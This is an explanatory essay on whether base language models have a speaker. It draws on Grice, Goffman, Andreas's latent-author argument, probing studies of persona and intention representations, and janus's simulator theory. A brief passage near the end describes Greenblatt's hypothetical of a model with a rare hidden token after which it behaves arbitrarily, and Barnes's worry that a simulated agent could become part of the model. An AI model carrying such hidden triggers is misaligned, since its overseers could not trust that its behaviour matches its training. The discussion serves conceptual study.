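# Whether Anyone Speaks in the Text of a Base Language Model

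## What is a base model, and what would make someone the speaker of its text?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a piece of text. It can write whole pages by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating. A base model is a language model trained only to make these predictions. It continues whatever text it is given, such as the opening of a recipe or half of a quarrel. The text it writes can include promises, opinions, childhood memories and the word "I", and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether those promises and memories are anyone's.

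### How a base model produces text

Developers call the training in prediction "pretraining". Millière and Buckner (2024) describe it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The developer gathers an enormous body of text (encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites, often computer code), and a program cuts it into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, so its early predictions are no better than chance. At each step, it predicts the next token in a stretch of real text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the prediction closer to the actual next token. After billions of steps, the predictions are very good.

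If x_1, x_2 and so on are the tokens of a document in order, the network computes

p(x_t | x_1 ... x_{t-1})

which is the probability of each possible token at position t, given all the tokens before it. Every token in the vocabulary gets a number, and the numbers add up to one. The usual penalty in training is −log p for the token that actually occurred. The penalty is zero if the network gave that token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. Multiplying these conditional probabilities along a document gives the probability of the whole document:

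p(x_1 ... x_n) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × ... × p(x_n | x_1 ... x_{n-1})

A network that has learned to predict tokens has also implicitly learned which documents are likely. The training penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a correct guess counts the same in a forged letter as in a land register. Millière and Buckner point out that a model with only this training has no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful or inoffensive language.

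To generate text, someone supplies a prompt and the program runs the same computation on it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "Once upon a time", after which the word "there" has a very high probability. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. The parameters stay fixed throughout. Only the text passes from one step to the next, along with stored intermediate results that the network could recompute from it. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to quite different documents on different runs.

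It doesn't follow that nobody is speaking just because the whole process consists of arithmetic and weighted random choices. Millière and Buckner call this style of inference the "Redescription Fallacy". One could equally describe a piano as hammers hitting strings and conclude that it cannot produce harmony. Anyone who denies that the network has some capacity has to show that a system of this description could not have it. Rejecting the inference does not by itself give a reason to think there is a speaker.

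### Before and after post-training

Few people use a base model directly. The chat assistants most people know have gone through post-training, and a common form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three stages. First, people rank several responses to the same prompt. A second model then learns from the rankings to score any response. Finally, the developer adjusts the original network so that its responses score higher. The resulting system has one recurring character, the helpful assistant, whose manner the developer has worked on at length.

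A base model has no such default character. If a prompt asks for the capital of Peru, the model may answer, or it may add four more quiz questions, because that question often appears in quizzes. It can still produce an assistant's replies if the prompt makes them likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention an early method for this, a prompt containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. The network is still a predictor, and the prompt has only changed which continuations are probable.

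### Three prompts

Three examples make the question more concrete. The examples and their continuations are invented, but a good base model readily produces continuations of this kind.

A beekeeper's web page begins, "I have kept bees on the slope above our village for nineteen years. Last winter was the hardest, because". The model continues, "the damp got into two of the hives and I lost both colonies by February. I tilt every hive forward now so the water runs off the floor." The slope doesn't exist and nobody lost any bees, but the advice about tilting is sensible, and a reader could act on it.

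A single base model can write both sides of a disagreement. For example, a prompt might contain a forum thread about a mountain pass. A user named ridgeline has written that the pass is open, because he drove over it that morning, and another user, marta_k, has replied that the barrier was down at noon. The prompt stops just after ridgeline's name, at the start of a new post. A plausible continuation is "Then they closed it after I came through, the road was dry at nine", followed by marta_k's name and the reply "The road office has listed it as closed since Friday. Which pass were you on?"

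The last example is a transcript whose turns are labeled User and Assistant. The User asks whether rainwater from a garden barrel is safe to drink, and the prompt ends after the label Assistant. The model continues, "I wouldn't recommend drinking it untreated. Runoff from a roof can carry bacteria from bird droppings." A base model may well keep going and write the label User and another question, perhaps about watering vegetables, because that is what tends to come next in a transcript. Chat products normally stop generation at the end of the assistant's turn, so it is easy to forget that the underlying model can also write the human's lines.

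### What a speaker is

A speaker, in the sense used here, is whoever means something by the words and is responsible for them. Producing the words is not enough, since loudspeakers and photocopiers do that too.

The best-known account of meaning something comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean". "Those spots mean measles" can be true only if the patient has measles, and Grice calls this natural meaning. "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" can be true even if the conductor has made a mistake, and it makes sense to ask who meant it. Grice calls this nonnatural meaning. A base model's text has plenty of natural meaning. American spellings in a continuation, for example, are a sign of American text in the prompt or the training data, much as spots are a sign of measles. The dispute is about whether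 the text also has nonnatural meaning.

Grice's analysis of it has three clauses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates with a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She means that the other driver's lights are off if she flashes hers intending:

1. that the other driver come to believe that his lights are off;
2. that he recognise this intention of hers;
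3. that his recognising it be part of his reason for the belief.

Grice adds the clauses one at a time and motivates each with a case. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene to make a detective suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief but doesn't want the detective to notice the intention, so he has not meant anything by the handkerchief. Herod, showing Salome the head of John the Baptist, does want her to see what he intends her to believe. But she can see that John is dead whether or not she recognizes Herod's intention, so Grice denies that this is a case of meaning in his sense. He makes the same point by comparing a photograph of a man being too familiar with someone's wife to a drawing of the scene. The photograph would raise the husband's suspicions even if he found it by accident, but the drawing informs him of something only if he takes the artist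 to be telling him something rather than doodling.

Grice extends the analysis to requests by letting the intended effect be an action, and he and others have revised it repeatedly. One difficulty is a man who supplies a forgotten name to jog a friend's memory. He means that the woman's name is Rose, but he does not expect his friend to believe it because of his intentions. Grice's later version therefore requires only that the audience come to think that the utterer believes something. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer, worried by cases of layered deception, required that the relevant intentions be common knowledge between the parties. These revisions change what the utterer must intend and how openly, but all of them still require an utterer. Grice explicitly denies that a conscious plan must accompany every remark, so the lack of inner rehearsal would not by itself disqualify a network.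 On his account, the bee page has a speaker only if some party intended readers to believe something about hives, at least partly because they recognized that they were meant to.

One party can answer for words that another utters or composes. The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Forms of Talk* (1981) offers the more useful vocabulary for this, dividing the speaker into three roles. The animator, or "the talking machine", produces the words. The author selects the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the party whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say. When a press secretary reads out the sentence "The government will not raise the tax," she is the animator, and the aide who drafted it is the author. The government is the principal because it breaks its word if the tax goes up, whatever the secretary privately thinks of the policy.

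People do guard the boundaries between these roles. A speechwriter, for example, is an author but neither animator nor principal. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric* opens with an anecdote about Ted Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter. When an audience member asked whether he had written the line "ask not what your country can do for you", he hesitated and replied, "Ask not." He more or less admitted that he wrote it, while keeping to the speechwriters' code of not claiming authorship.

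According to Goffman, when a man recounts that years ago he said "shut the window", the "I" of his story is a figure in the world he is describing, connected to the man now talking only by biographical continuity. A story can embed other people in the same way. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a woman's account of visiting friends in their new house, where her husband asked whether they had picked the wallpaper or been forced to accept it. When she repeats the question, she animates it, but her husband is its author and principal, as well as a character in her story. The "I" of the bee page is certainly a figure of this sort, but it is uncertain whether that figure connects to anyone outside the page.

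### The candidates

Several parties could have a claim to be the speaker of a base model's text:

- The network, which computes the probabilities behind every word and so comes closest to being the animator. It is less clear that it is an author, since a random draw makes the final selection of each token.
- A character in the text, such as the beekeeper, ridgeline or the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to discuss the beliefs and goals of characters in a generated story, while they consider it potentially fraught to attribute such things to the network. Simulator theory, which treats the network as something that generates characters, rests on a similar distinction.
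- The implied author, meaning the writer whom the document as a whole suggests. Marks and colleagues print a short story, part prompt and part continuation by a Claude base model, in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself. To continue it, they argue, the model has to represent what Linda and David want and also what the story's implicit author is up to.
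- The people who wrote the training data. Real beekeepers meant what they wrote about damp, though none of them wrote this page.
- The person who writes the prompt or publishes the result, perhaps under his own name.
- The developer, who chose the data and built the system.
- Nobody.

More than one of these answers could be right, because different parties can fill different roles in Goffman's scheme. The answer could also differ between the bee page and the forum thread.

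### Meaning, meaning it, and asserting it

People often confuse three questions about such text: whether the words have meaning, whether anyone means them, and whether anyone asserts them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) openly bases its answer to the first on its answer to the second. It argues that a speaker's communicative intentions are necessary to settle what an expression means on a particular occasion, that language models cannot have such intentions, and that their outputs therefore have no meaning. The conclusion depends mainly on the first premise. Grice distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a particular speaker means by it, and someone who accepts that distinction can agree that nobody means the sentence about tilting hives and still hold that it is a meaningful sentence of English. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and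 conclude that somebody is behind a page because it makes sense.

Grice himself noticed an awkward case, a traffic light changing to red. He was inclined to say that the change meant that the traffic was to stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the Corporation, meant this by it. He still thought the case involved "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions", but he left open whose.

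Assertion requires more than meaning something by one's words. Someone who says "Put a beer in the fridge!" means something but asserts nothing. Similarly, a person who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" does not assert that it is raining, although the words "it is raining" have their ordinary meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* uses the umbrella example to explain the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between an utterance's content and its force, which is what the person does with the content, such as putting it forward as true or asking about it. The entry also mentions an obsolete label on a bottle, which still presents something as true in a weak sense although nobody is asserting it any longer.

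Both users' posts in the forum thread are plain English, and within the thread ridgeline seems to mean what he writes. Suppose a driver finds the thread online, believes ridgeline and sets off for a pass that is closed. He got a false belief from reading a meaningful sentence, but someone told him a falsehood only if someone asserted that the pass was open.

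## What does a base model work out about who wrote a document?

Knowing who is writing a forum post about a mountain pass makes it easier to predict the rest of the post. A local who drove up this morning will probably mention ice or a barrier, while someone who is joking may invent an absurd hazard. Web text seldom comes with a label describing its writer, but a reader can infer a good deal from the wording. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Because these persist, a predictor that infers them from the start of a text can better predict the rest. A base model's training penalty falls if its predictions take the author into account, even though nobody tells it to look for authors.

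A latent author is a hypothesis about who wrote a text, which a predictor may use even though the writer's name isn't in the data. Saying that a network "works out" the author means only that its internal state and predictions vary with the likely author, not that it deliberates.

### Andreas's argument

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) develops this idea into a general account of what predictors can learn. In Andreas's account, a writer has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, and from these forms a communicative intention, which leads to an utterance. The training data preserve only the utterances, so a common objection is that a language model cannot learn what people are trying to do with words. Andreas replies that a network that predicts utterances well may develop internal states that correspond to the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions,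 in the way that language models come to represent grammar without anyone labeling the nouns for them.

One of his examples is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the program happens to draw "sentient" as the next word, a plausible continuation depends on what else a believer in sentient rutabagas is likely to believe. The training data can't contain many such people, so the network has to produce the continuation by some means other than copying them.

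Andreas claims that, while predicting text, current models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, and of other agents mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations help to cause the continuation, much as a writer's state of mind helps to cause what the writer says. He calls language models models of intentional communication only in this "specific, narrow sense".

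Andreas's claims are about the people a text suggests, and he does not treat the network as another person. He illustrates the difference with a small experiment. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author: some accept one set of statements, A, others accept a different set, B, and the rest accept everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is an unsigned list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network (an older kind of language model) to predict them.

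When Andreas sampled new articles from the network, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who accepts everything, roughly the proportions in the training data. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also control the output. When he set the initial state to the average for A articles, the network produced A statements 89% of the time. He then asks whether the network as a whole is an agent with communicative intent, and answers, "Clearly not." The network contradicts itself from one article to the next. He adds in a footnote that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the network as a whole to believe or disbelieve any given proposition.

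### The ideal case as a mixture

The encyclopedia is an example of a mixture, in which each document comes from one of several sources and the reader doesn't know which. An ideal predictor of such documents would compute

p(next | text) = sum over authors a of p(next | a, text) × p(a | text)

The last factor is the probability that author a wrote the text so far, and the factor before it is the probability that this author would write the word in question next. The predictor multiplies the two for each candidate author and adds up the results.

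Suppose a post has got as far as "The pass is", and the text leaves two candidates: a sincere local with probability 0.7 and a joker with probability 0.3. The local would write "closed" next with probability 0.6, and the joker with probability 0.1. The mixture gives

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45

If the program draws "closed", the word becomes part of the text and counts as evidence about the writer. The local accounts for 0.42 of the total 0.45, so the probability that the local is writing rises to 0.42 / 0.45, or about 0.93. If the program had drawn any other word, that probability would have dropped to about 0.51. The random draw therefore changes the estimate of who is writing, even though there is no writer for the estimate to match.

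Drawing each word from the mixture and then updating the weights gives a post of any length the same probability as picking one author at random at the start and having that author write every word. Suppose that after "closed" the local would write "since" with probability 0.5 and the joker with probability 0.2. The mixture with updated weights then gives "since" a probability of 0.48, so the two words together have probability 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216. If one author is picked at the start, with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and writes both words, their probability is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, which is also 0.216. The results match because Bayes' rule divides at each step by the probability of the word just drawn, which cancels when the steps are multiplied together.

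A finished post from an ideal mixture therefore has exactly the same distribution as a post by one author drawn at the start. This helps explain how sampling one token at a time can produce a page that seems to come from one person. But the program draws only tokens, and no step selects the local or rules out the joker. As Andreas describes it, the model starts without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs, and each sampled token adds some information about the speaker.

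A base model doesn't draw an author, which matters in practice when experimenters use one to imitate people in dialogue. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use base models this way in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, and they give the same formula with a continuous range of author states in place of a list. They warn that if an experimenter describes a person by a few traits and runs the model twice, the two runs may add further traits that conflict. They don't regard this as a mistake by the model, because the description fits many people and each run narrows it differently. To keep the traits from one run, the experimenter has to write them into the next prompt, because they aren't stored anywhere else.

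The predicted probability may also differ from every candidate author's. In the example, the mixture gives "closed" a probability of 0.45, while the local's figure is 0.6 and the joker's is 0.1. The 0.45 does not measure a single author's doubt about the road. Even if one author were certain to write "closed" and the other certain to write "open", the mixture would still give both words probabilities between 0 and 1, entirely because of uncertainty about who is writing.

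### Why the formula does not say who the authors are

We can't conclude from these probabilities that the model contains a sincere local and a joker. A single resident who is in a joking mood for three posts out of ten would give every possible post exactly the probability it has now. So would a set of authors, one for each possible post, who each write only that post and are assigned its probability. Between these extremes, there are infinitely many other ways to divide the distribution among authors.

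Any distribution over documents can be written as a mixture of authors, so a model's output fitting such a mixture is no evidence that there are two authors, or even one. The formula works just as well for text that nobody meant. Andreas notes that real training data include text from automated processes with no intention behind them.

The hidden variable can also be a "concept" instead of an author, as in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which uses almost the same equation. In short biographies, for example, a nationality tends to follow a name and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" makes this pattern likely, so "Marie Curie was" leads to "Polish". Xie and colleagues proved that a predictor that fits its training distribution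 perfectly identifies the concept behind the prompt, given enough examples and a concept distinct enough from the alternatives. Small networks trained on synthetic data learned from examples in a similar way. The concept is closer to a genre than to a writer, but the proof holds under either interpretation.

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The local starts at 7 to 3, the word "closed" favours the local by 6 to 1, and multiplying these gives 14 to 1, which is the 0.93 from before. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested whether real networks update this way, using a formula based on the same rule. They filled prompts with up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of some persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as that persona would.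 The formula's predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98. However, the formula discounts evidence as examples accumulate, which an ideal mixture would not do. All the models had also been post-trained, so the result is at best suggestive about base models.

Choosing one division into authors over another requires facts beyond the output probabilities, such as who wrote the training data or how the network arrives at its predictions.

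### How close real base models come

Kang and colleagues measured how well base models reproduce the range of things people write. They gave base and post-trained versions of the same networks the beginnings of real conversations and sampled eight continuations for each. They compared these continuations with what the human participants had written using MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. Their base models with more than 10 billion parameters scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit threads and on the human turns of two collections of chatbot conversations. The post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

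One of their transcripts shows the difference. A traveller with a private list of wishes for a trip was asked how he was doing. The human participant said he was all right, thanks, and the base model wrote much the same. The post-trained model immediately said it wanted outdoor seating.

These results support the mixture as a description of the output. They can't show that the networks keep track of authors internally, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same output, as the resident with the joking moods illustrates. Models also depart from the ideal. Kang and colleagues report that base models may lose some of the simulated person's state of mind over long conversations, whereas an ideal mixture would only become surer of its author. Andreas opens with a more obvious failure, a passage no coherent author would write, in which the narrator says "I never ate grilled cheese before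 my mother died" and then recalls that she always made it for him as a child. However, the sample came from a post-trained version of GPT-3, and Andreas took the most likely word at each step instead of drawing at random. With words chosen that way, even a perfect mixture isn't guaranteed to produce text that reads like one author's work.

### Author traits inside the network

Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a text from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. If the probe succeeds on texts it has not seen, the information is present in the activations in an easily readable form. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, so researchers test that by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes.

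Andreas recounts an early case, the sentiment neuron. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activation of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was favourable. Forcing that neuron to a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Because the network had been trained only to predict text, this directly supports both of Andreas's claims, although sentiment is a rather crude feature of an author's attitude.

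In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested that reliable sources share recognizable features, such as a formal style, so a network could represent a "truthful persona" and answer accordingly. They tested this on Alpaca, a network that had already gone through post-training. From the question alone, their probe predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, which is above chance but not by a wide margin. They also trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic by invented agents. Probing for truthfulness was easier when some agents were reliable on every operation than when each was reliable on different operations, as one would expect if the probe was detecting a type of author.

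*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, July 2026) comes closest to testing for intention in base models. Kwon wrote 120 messages in which someone shares a thing they have made. Half of the senders want it appreciated and half want it criticized. Both versions end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the clause before that differs, saying either that the sender is proud of the thing or wants to hear its flaws. Kwon used eight phrasings for each wish and trained a probe to identify the wish from the network's state after the whole message, always testing it on a phrasing left out of its training. The probe scored 0.99 in the base checkpoints of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that used only the words of the message scored 0.48, no better than guessing. The post-trained versions did about equally well, so the ability evidently comes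 from pretraining.

This is strong evidence that a base network represents more than the words in the text, but the base test covers only wishes that the sender has just stated. The critical versions also contain a request ("be blunt") that the others lack, so the probe might partly be detecting requests. Kwon ruled this out by putting a request in both versions, and also tested wishes that a reader has to infer, for instance from a mention that the thing is a birthday present for the sender's mother or is going into a portfolio. Probes recovered the inferred wish with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy, compared with 0.65 for the words alone. Both checks used post-trained models, as did the experiments in which Kwon altered the activations. Base models would probably pass them too, but the study did not show this.

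In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence from base models. They studied saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from different stages of its pretraining. To find a direction for cruelty, for example, they prompted the model at each stage with a description of a cruel person called Alex and with one of a harmless Alex, and had it continue both. The direction is the average difference between the activations in the two cases. Adding it to the activations on neutral prompts made the text crueller after only 0.22% of pretraining. With the methods they compared in non-chat models, the direction raised the average cruelty score by 11.2 points on a 100-point scale, from a baseline of 1.5. The direction for humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

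The traits in this experiment belong to Alex, though, who is a character. A novelist can write a cruel character without being cruel, and a network can likewise represent Alex as cruel without representing anything about who is telling the story. Moskvoretskii and colleagues got similar effects with dialogues and narratives in place of descriptions, but Alex was a character in those too. So the experiment supports Andreas's claim about agents mentioned in a text better than his claim about the agent who produced it.

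It is harder to study whether a model identifies who produced a text, because texts by different producers usually differ in vocabulary. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six base models and their post-trained versions on German texts by humans and by AI systems. It measured how well the two groups could be separated using d′ (d-prime), where zero means no separation. Probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages and did far better on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But a classifier that only counted words reached 1.73 on the chats and was nearly perfect on the rest. Vocabulary alone could therefore explain the probes' results, unlike those in Kwon's study.

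Another of Laubrock's results makes a general sense of authorship even less plausible. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on the newspaper articles tended to score human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones, with a d′ of about −0.5, so whatever marks an AI text in one genre can mark a human text in another. When Laubrock asked the base models whether a human or an AI had written a text, their preferences mostly didn't reflect the available information. In 17 of 18 combinations of base model and text type, the d′ lay between −0.68 and 0.60. This doesn't refute Andreas's claim that the information affects how a model continues a text, because a base model that continues a quiz may well predict a poor answer. But it does mean that one can't find out what a network represents about an author by asking it.

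Ordinary pretraining may also teach a network less about authorship than it could learn. *Beyond URLs* (2025) compares a standard network, trained only on the text of documents, with networks that were also given extra information about each document, such as its web address. Probes recovered authorship least accurately from the standard network.

### Representing an intention and having one

Even if better probes found the intentions of latent authors in every base model, it would not follow that the network has those intentions. In the worked example, an ideal predictor gives weight to both a local who wants to inform the reader and a joker who wants to fool him. If representing an intention were enough for having it, the network would intend a single word both to inform the reader and to fool him.

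An intention can have nearly all of the weight without being the model's own. With the birdhouse messages, the probe recovers the sender's wish for criticism almost perfectly, but the wish is still the sender's. A friend who reads such a message also understands what the sender wants, without wanting anyone to criticize a birdhouse.

A defender of Andreas has a better reply, based on his second claim. In a base model, the represented intention helps to produce the continuation, whereas the friend's understanding does not produce the sender's words. Andreas is willing to say that, in the right context, language models have beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's motion planner does. If a state counts as an intention because of what it brings about, then a state that reliably produces the local's sentences is fairly close to the local's intention to inform.

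A base network's representation of an author's intentions may not be close enough to having intentions of its own. A forger who writes a letter from a dead aunt can fit every sentence to the aunt's supposed wishes without sharing them. Grice's analysis requires someone who intends the reader to believe something, and representing the aunt's intentions does not meet that requirement, however detailed the representation is or however much it shapes the letter. The forger does have such an intention, since she wants the heirs to believe that the aunt wrote to them, but measuring how well she understands the aunt would not reveal it. Likewise, evidence that a base network has aims of its own would have to come from something other than a probe for the author's aims.

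## If the model simulates authors, does it speak as any of them?

A network can represent a local's wish to inform and a joker's wish to fool without having either wish. Writers on AI had no name for such a network until the pseudonymous writer janus proposed "simulator" in the 2022 essay "Simulators". The usual categories were agents, which pursue goals; oracles, which give true answers; and genies and tools, which carry out commands. Janus argued that a base model fits none of them. It may answer a question correctly in one document and continue a celebrity's misguided post with more misguided claims in another, because in each case that is what probably comes next.

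### The rule and what it generates

Janus calls the goal of this kind of training the simulation objective. The penalty of −log p for the token that occurred is a proper scoring rule, which means that on average it is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that at a certain point in threads about mountain passes, people write "open" 70% of the time and "closed" 30% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the average penalty is about 0.61 for a network that gives "open" a probability of 0.7, and about 1.39 for one that gives it 0.99. Training therefore pushes the network to reproduce the disagreement in its data rather than settle on one answer.

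This training also involves no readers. Each next token comes from a real document, so the network's predictions never affect what it has to predict next, and nothing rewards it for changing anyone's mind. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Janus Simulators*, contrasts the network with a person who has to predict the text of a manuscript and might call the librarian at Oxford to ask what it says. The network just predicts the text, even if it could describe how to make such a call.

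The simulation begins when a program runs the network in a loop to generate text. Janus compares the network's fixed parameters to the laws of physics and the text to a world that evolves under them. The network is the simulator, and the characters and processes that appear in the text are simulacra. Simulacra need not be agents, so a rockfall on the mountain road would be one too. Janus also compares the simulation to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a short fixed rule. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, but the rule doesn't move.

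The distinction guards against attributing a character's behavior to the network. janus points out that when a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the material, even though the student obeyed those laws. Another student can do well under the same laws. Likewise, ridgeline's post doesn't show that the network believes the pass is open.

Janus acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because laws and configurations play different roles in the two cases. A student's knowledge of history is in her brain, not in the laws of physics. But most of what ridgeline seems to know about mountain roads comes from the network's parameters, since the thread supplies only a few dozen words. The simulator contributes far more to ridgeline than physics contributes to any student, so it is less obvious that we can ignore the simulator when we ask who is talking.

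Janus quotes a remark about GPT-3, then OpenAI's new language model, that the philosopher David Chalmers made in 2020 in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. Chalmers thought GPT-3 didn't look much like an agent, because it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He called it "more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". He added that it might be an engine that could drive many agents, and that those agents might be the systems to assess for agency and consciousness. The engine comparison is closer to janus's view because it separates the model from the agents it drives, whereas the chameleon comparison implies a single agent that changes its appearance.

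Janus's most general claim, the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. Janus argues that this follows from an older thesis in AI safety, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and the assumption that agents are in principle predictable. For example, a good predictor can write a villain's clever plan and then his downfall, because ambitious villains in stories tend to fail. In a footnote, janus adds the condition that training has in fact produced a network aligned with the prediction objective.

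### One rule, both sides of a quarrel

Janus doesn't discuss speakers in Grice's sense, but the essay provides the materials for an argument about them. Applied to the thread about the pass, it runs as follows:

1. The same rule produces ridgeline's posts and marta_k's posts, with equal readiness.
2. Something that produces both sides of a quarrel with equal readiness stands behind neither.
3. The speaker of a post in a quarrel stands behind what the post says.
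4. Therefore the rule is not the speaker of these posts.

Equal readiness has to mean that changing the prompt is enough to change which side the continuation favours. It can't mean equal probability, because if people on real forums usually give way when someone cites the road office, the continuations will usually favour marta_k. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example of the prompt's effect in the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues. Given "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", GPT-3 continues as Sarah and talks favourably about science, but if the prompt introduces Bob, who thinks science is all nonsense, it continues as Bob and disparages science. She concluded that the model lacks a coherent identity or belief state across contexts. Her example wouldn't reveal a slight leaning that appears only when the prompt favours neither side.

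The training objective alone does not guarantee equal readiness, as an example from Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, shows. Imagine giving a model an extra token that never occurs in real text, and giving that token a probability of 1% at every step. The penalty on real text rises by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens will contain the extra token with probability 1 − 0.99^1000, or 0.99996. After it appears, the model could do anything without affecting the penalty, such as taking ridgeline's side in every quarrel. The example is artificial, but it means that one has to check for equal readiness in the text a model actually generates. Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, raises a related possibility that she considers speculative. An agent that a model simulates might accidentally become part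 of the model itself, which would narrow the gap between the rule and one of its characters.

Equal readiness to argue either side also may not show that the network stands behind neither. A barrister who tells the jury that her client was at home would have argued just as readily that he wasn't if the other side had hired her. She still speaks, because she intends to persuade the jury on this occasion. So we would also have to know that the network has no such intention on the run that produces ridgeline's post. Equal readiness across runs is some evidence that it has none, since a lasting aim would probably make the network favor one side, but it doesn't rule out an aim that is present only with some prompts.

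The thread supports the argument better than the courtroom does, because the model produces both sides in a single run, a few lines apart. The aim expressed in the text reverses whenever the username changes, so it seems to be ridgeline's aim and then marta_k's. It would be strange to attribute these opposing aims to the network as well.

Novelists also write both sides of a quarrel on the same page, and they still say things through their books. A novelist might give a stubborn driver all the best lines and still make clear the harm his stubbornness does. In Goffman's terms, she is the author of the driver's lines but not their principal, though she may well be the principal of what the whole book says. Someone committed to neither character's words can therefore still say something through the whole document. This doesn't refute the argument, because its conclusion is only about the individual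 posts.

One can try to extend the argument to whole documents, but it would still need independent evidence that the network has no communicative intention on the occasion. The rule that produced this thread could also produce one in which marta_k turns out to have been lying about the barrier, or one that trails off into an advertisement for snow chains. If a novelist drew her ending at random every morning, we would hesitate to credit her with a view about stubbornness. But a hired writer who will take on any plot still tries to affect readers with the plot she is given, as the barrister does with her brief.

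Even if the argument succeeds, it eliminates only one candidate for the speaker. People also depend on neutral processes, so a model's dependence on one doesn't show that nobody is speaking, as *Simulators* is sometimes taken to imply. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* says that at the level where an AI predicts the next token, a person predicts the next sense datum. If ridgeline and marta_k were real people, the same laws would govern both their brains, and ridgeline would still have said that the pass was open. So the speaker may be something that the rule produces.

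### The author behind the characters

The implied author seems the best candidate for the speaker, because it could do for the thread what a novelist does for her book. Janus describes something similar when remarking that fictional characters are "implicitly puppeteered by a virtual author who has orthogonal intentions of their own". For example, a villain wants the throne, but the virtual author wants a good story, in which the villain probably loses. This would explain how a text can have a structure that none of its characters intends. However, janus also notes that overambitious people tend to fall in accounts of real life, where no author arranged their downfall. A network could therefore learn to write the villain's ruin without representing an author.

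The virtual author also changes with the prompt, as the characters do. If the forum thread is headed "Winning entries, tall tales competition", the virtual author is a humorist having fun with a stubborn driver. If it is headed "Why you should check for road closures", the virtual author is a safety officer making a point. The posts by ridgeline could be identical under both headings. The humorist and the safety officer are simulacra like ridgeline, except that each seems to have written the whole document.

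Without a heading, the thread may not have an implied author. Each user in an ordinary forum thread writes only their own posts, and nobody composes the whole. A model can predict such a thread well without representing anyone who arranged it, even though a single network generates all of this one.

Literary critics call the figure that readers construct from a text the implied author. Readers may credit this figure with a design that the actual writer disowns or never noticed. A published memoir also has an actual writer, whom readers can question if the brave man on the page turns out to have been a coward. The bee page has a narrator and an implied author but no such writer, unless someone who prompted or published the page takes on that role.

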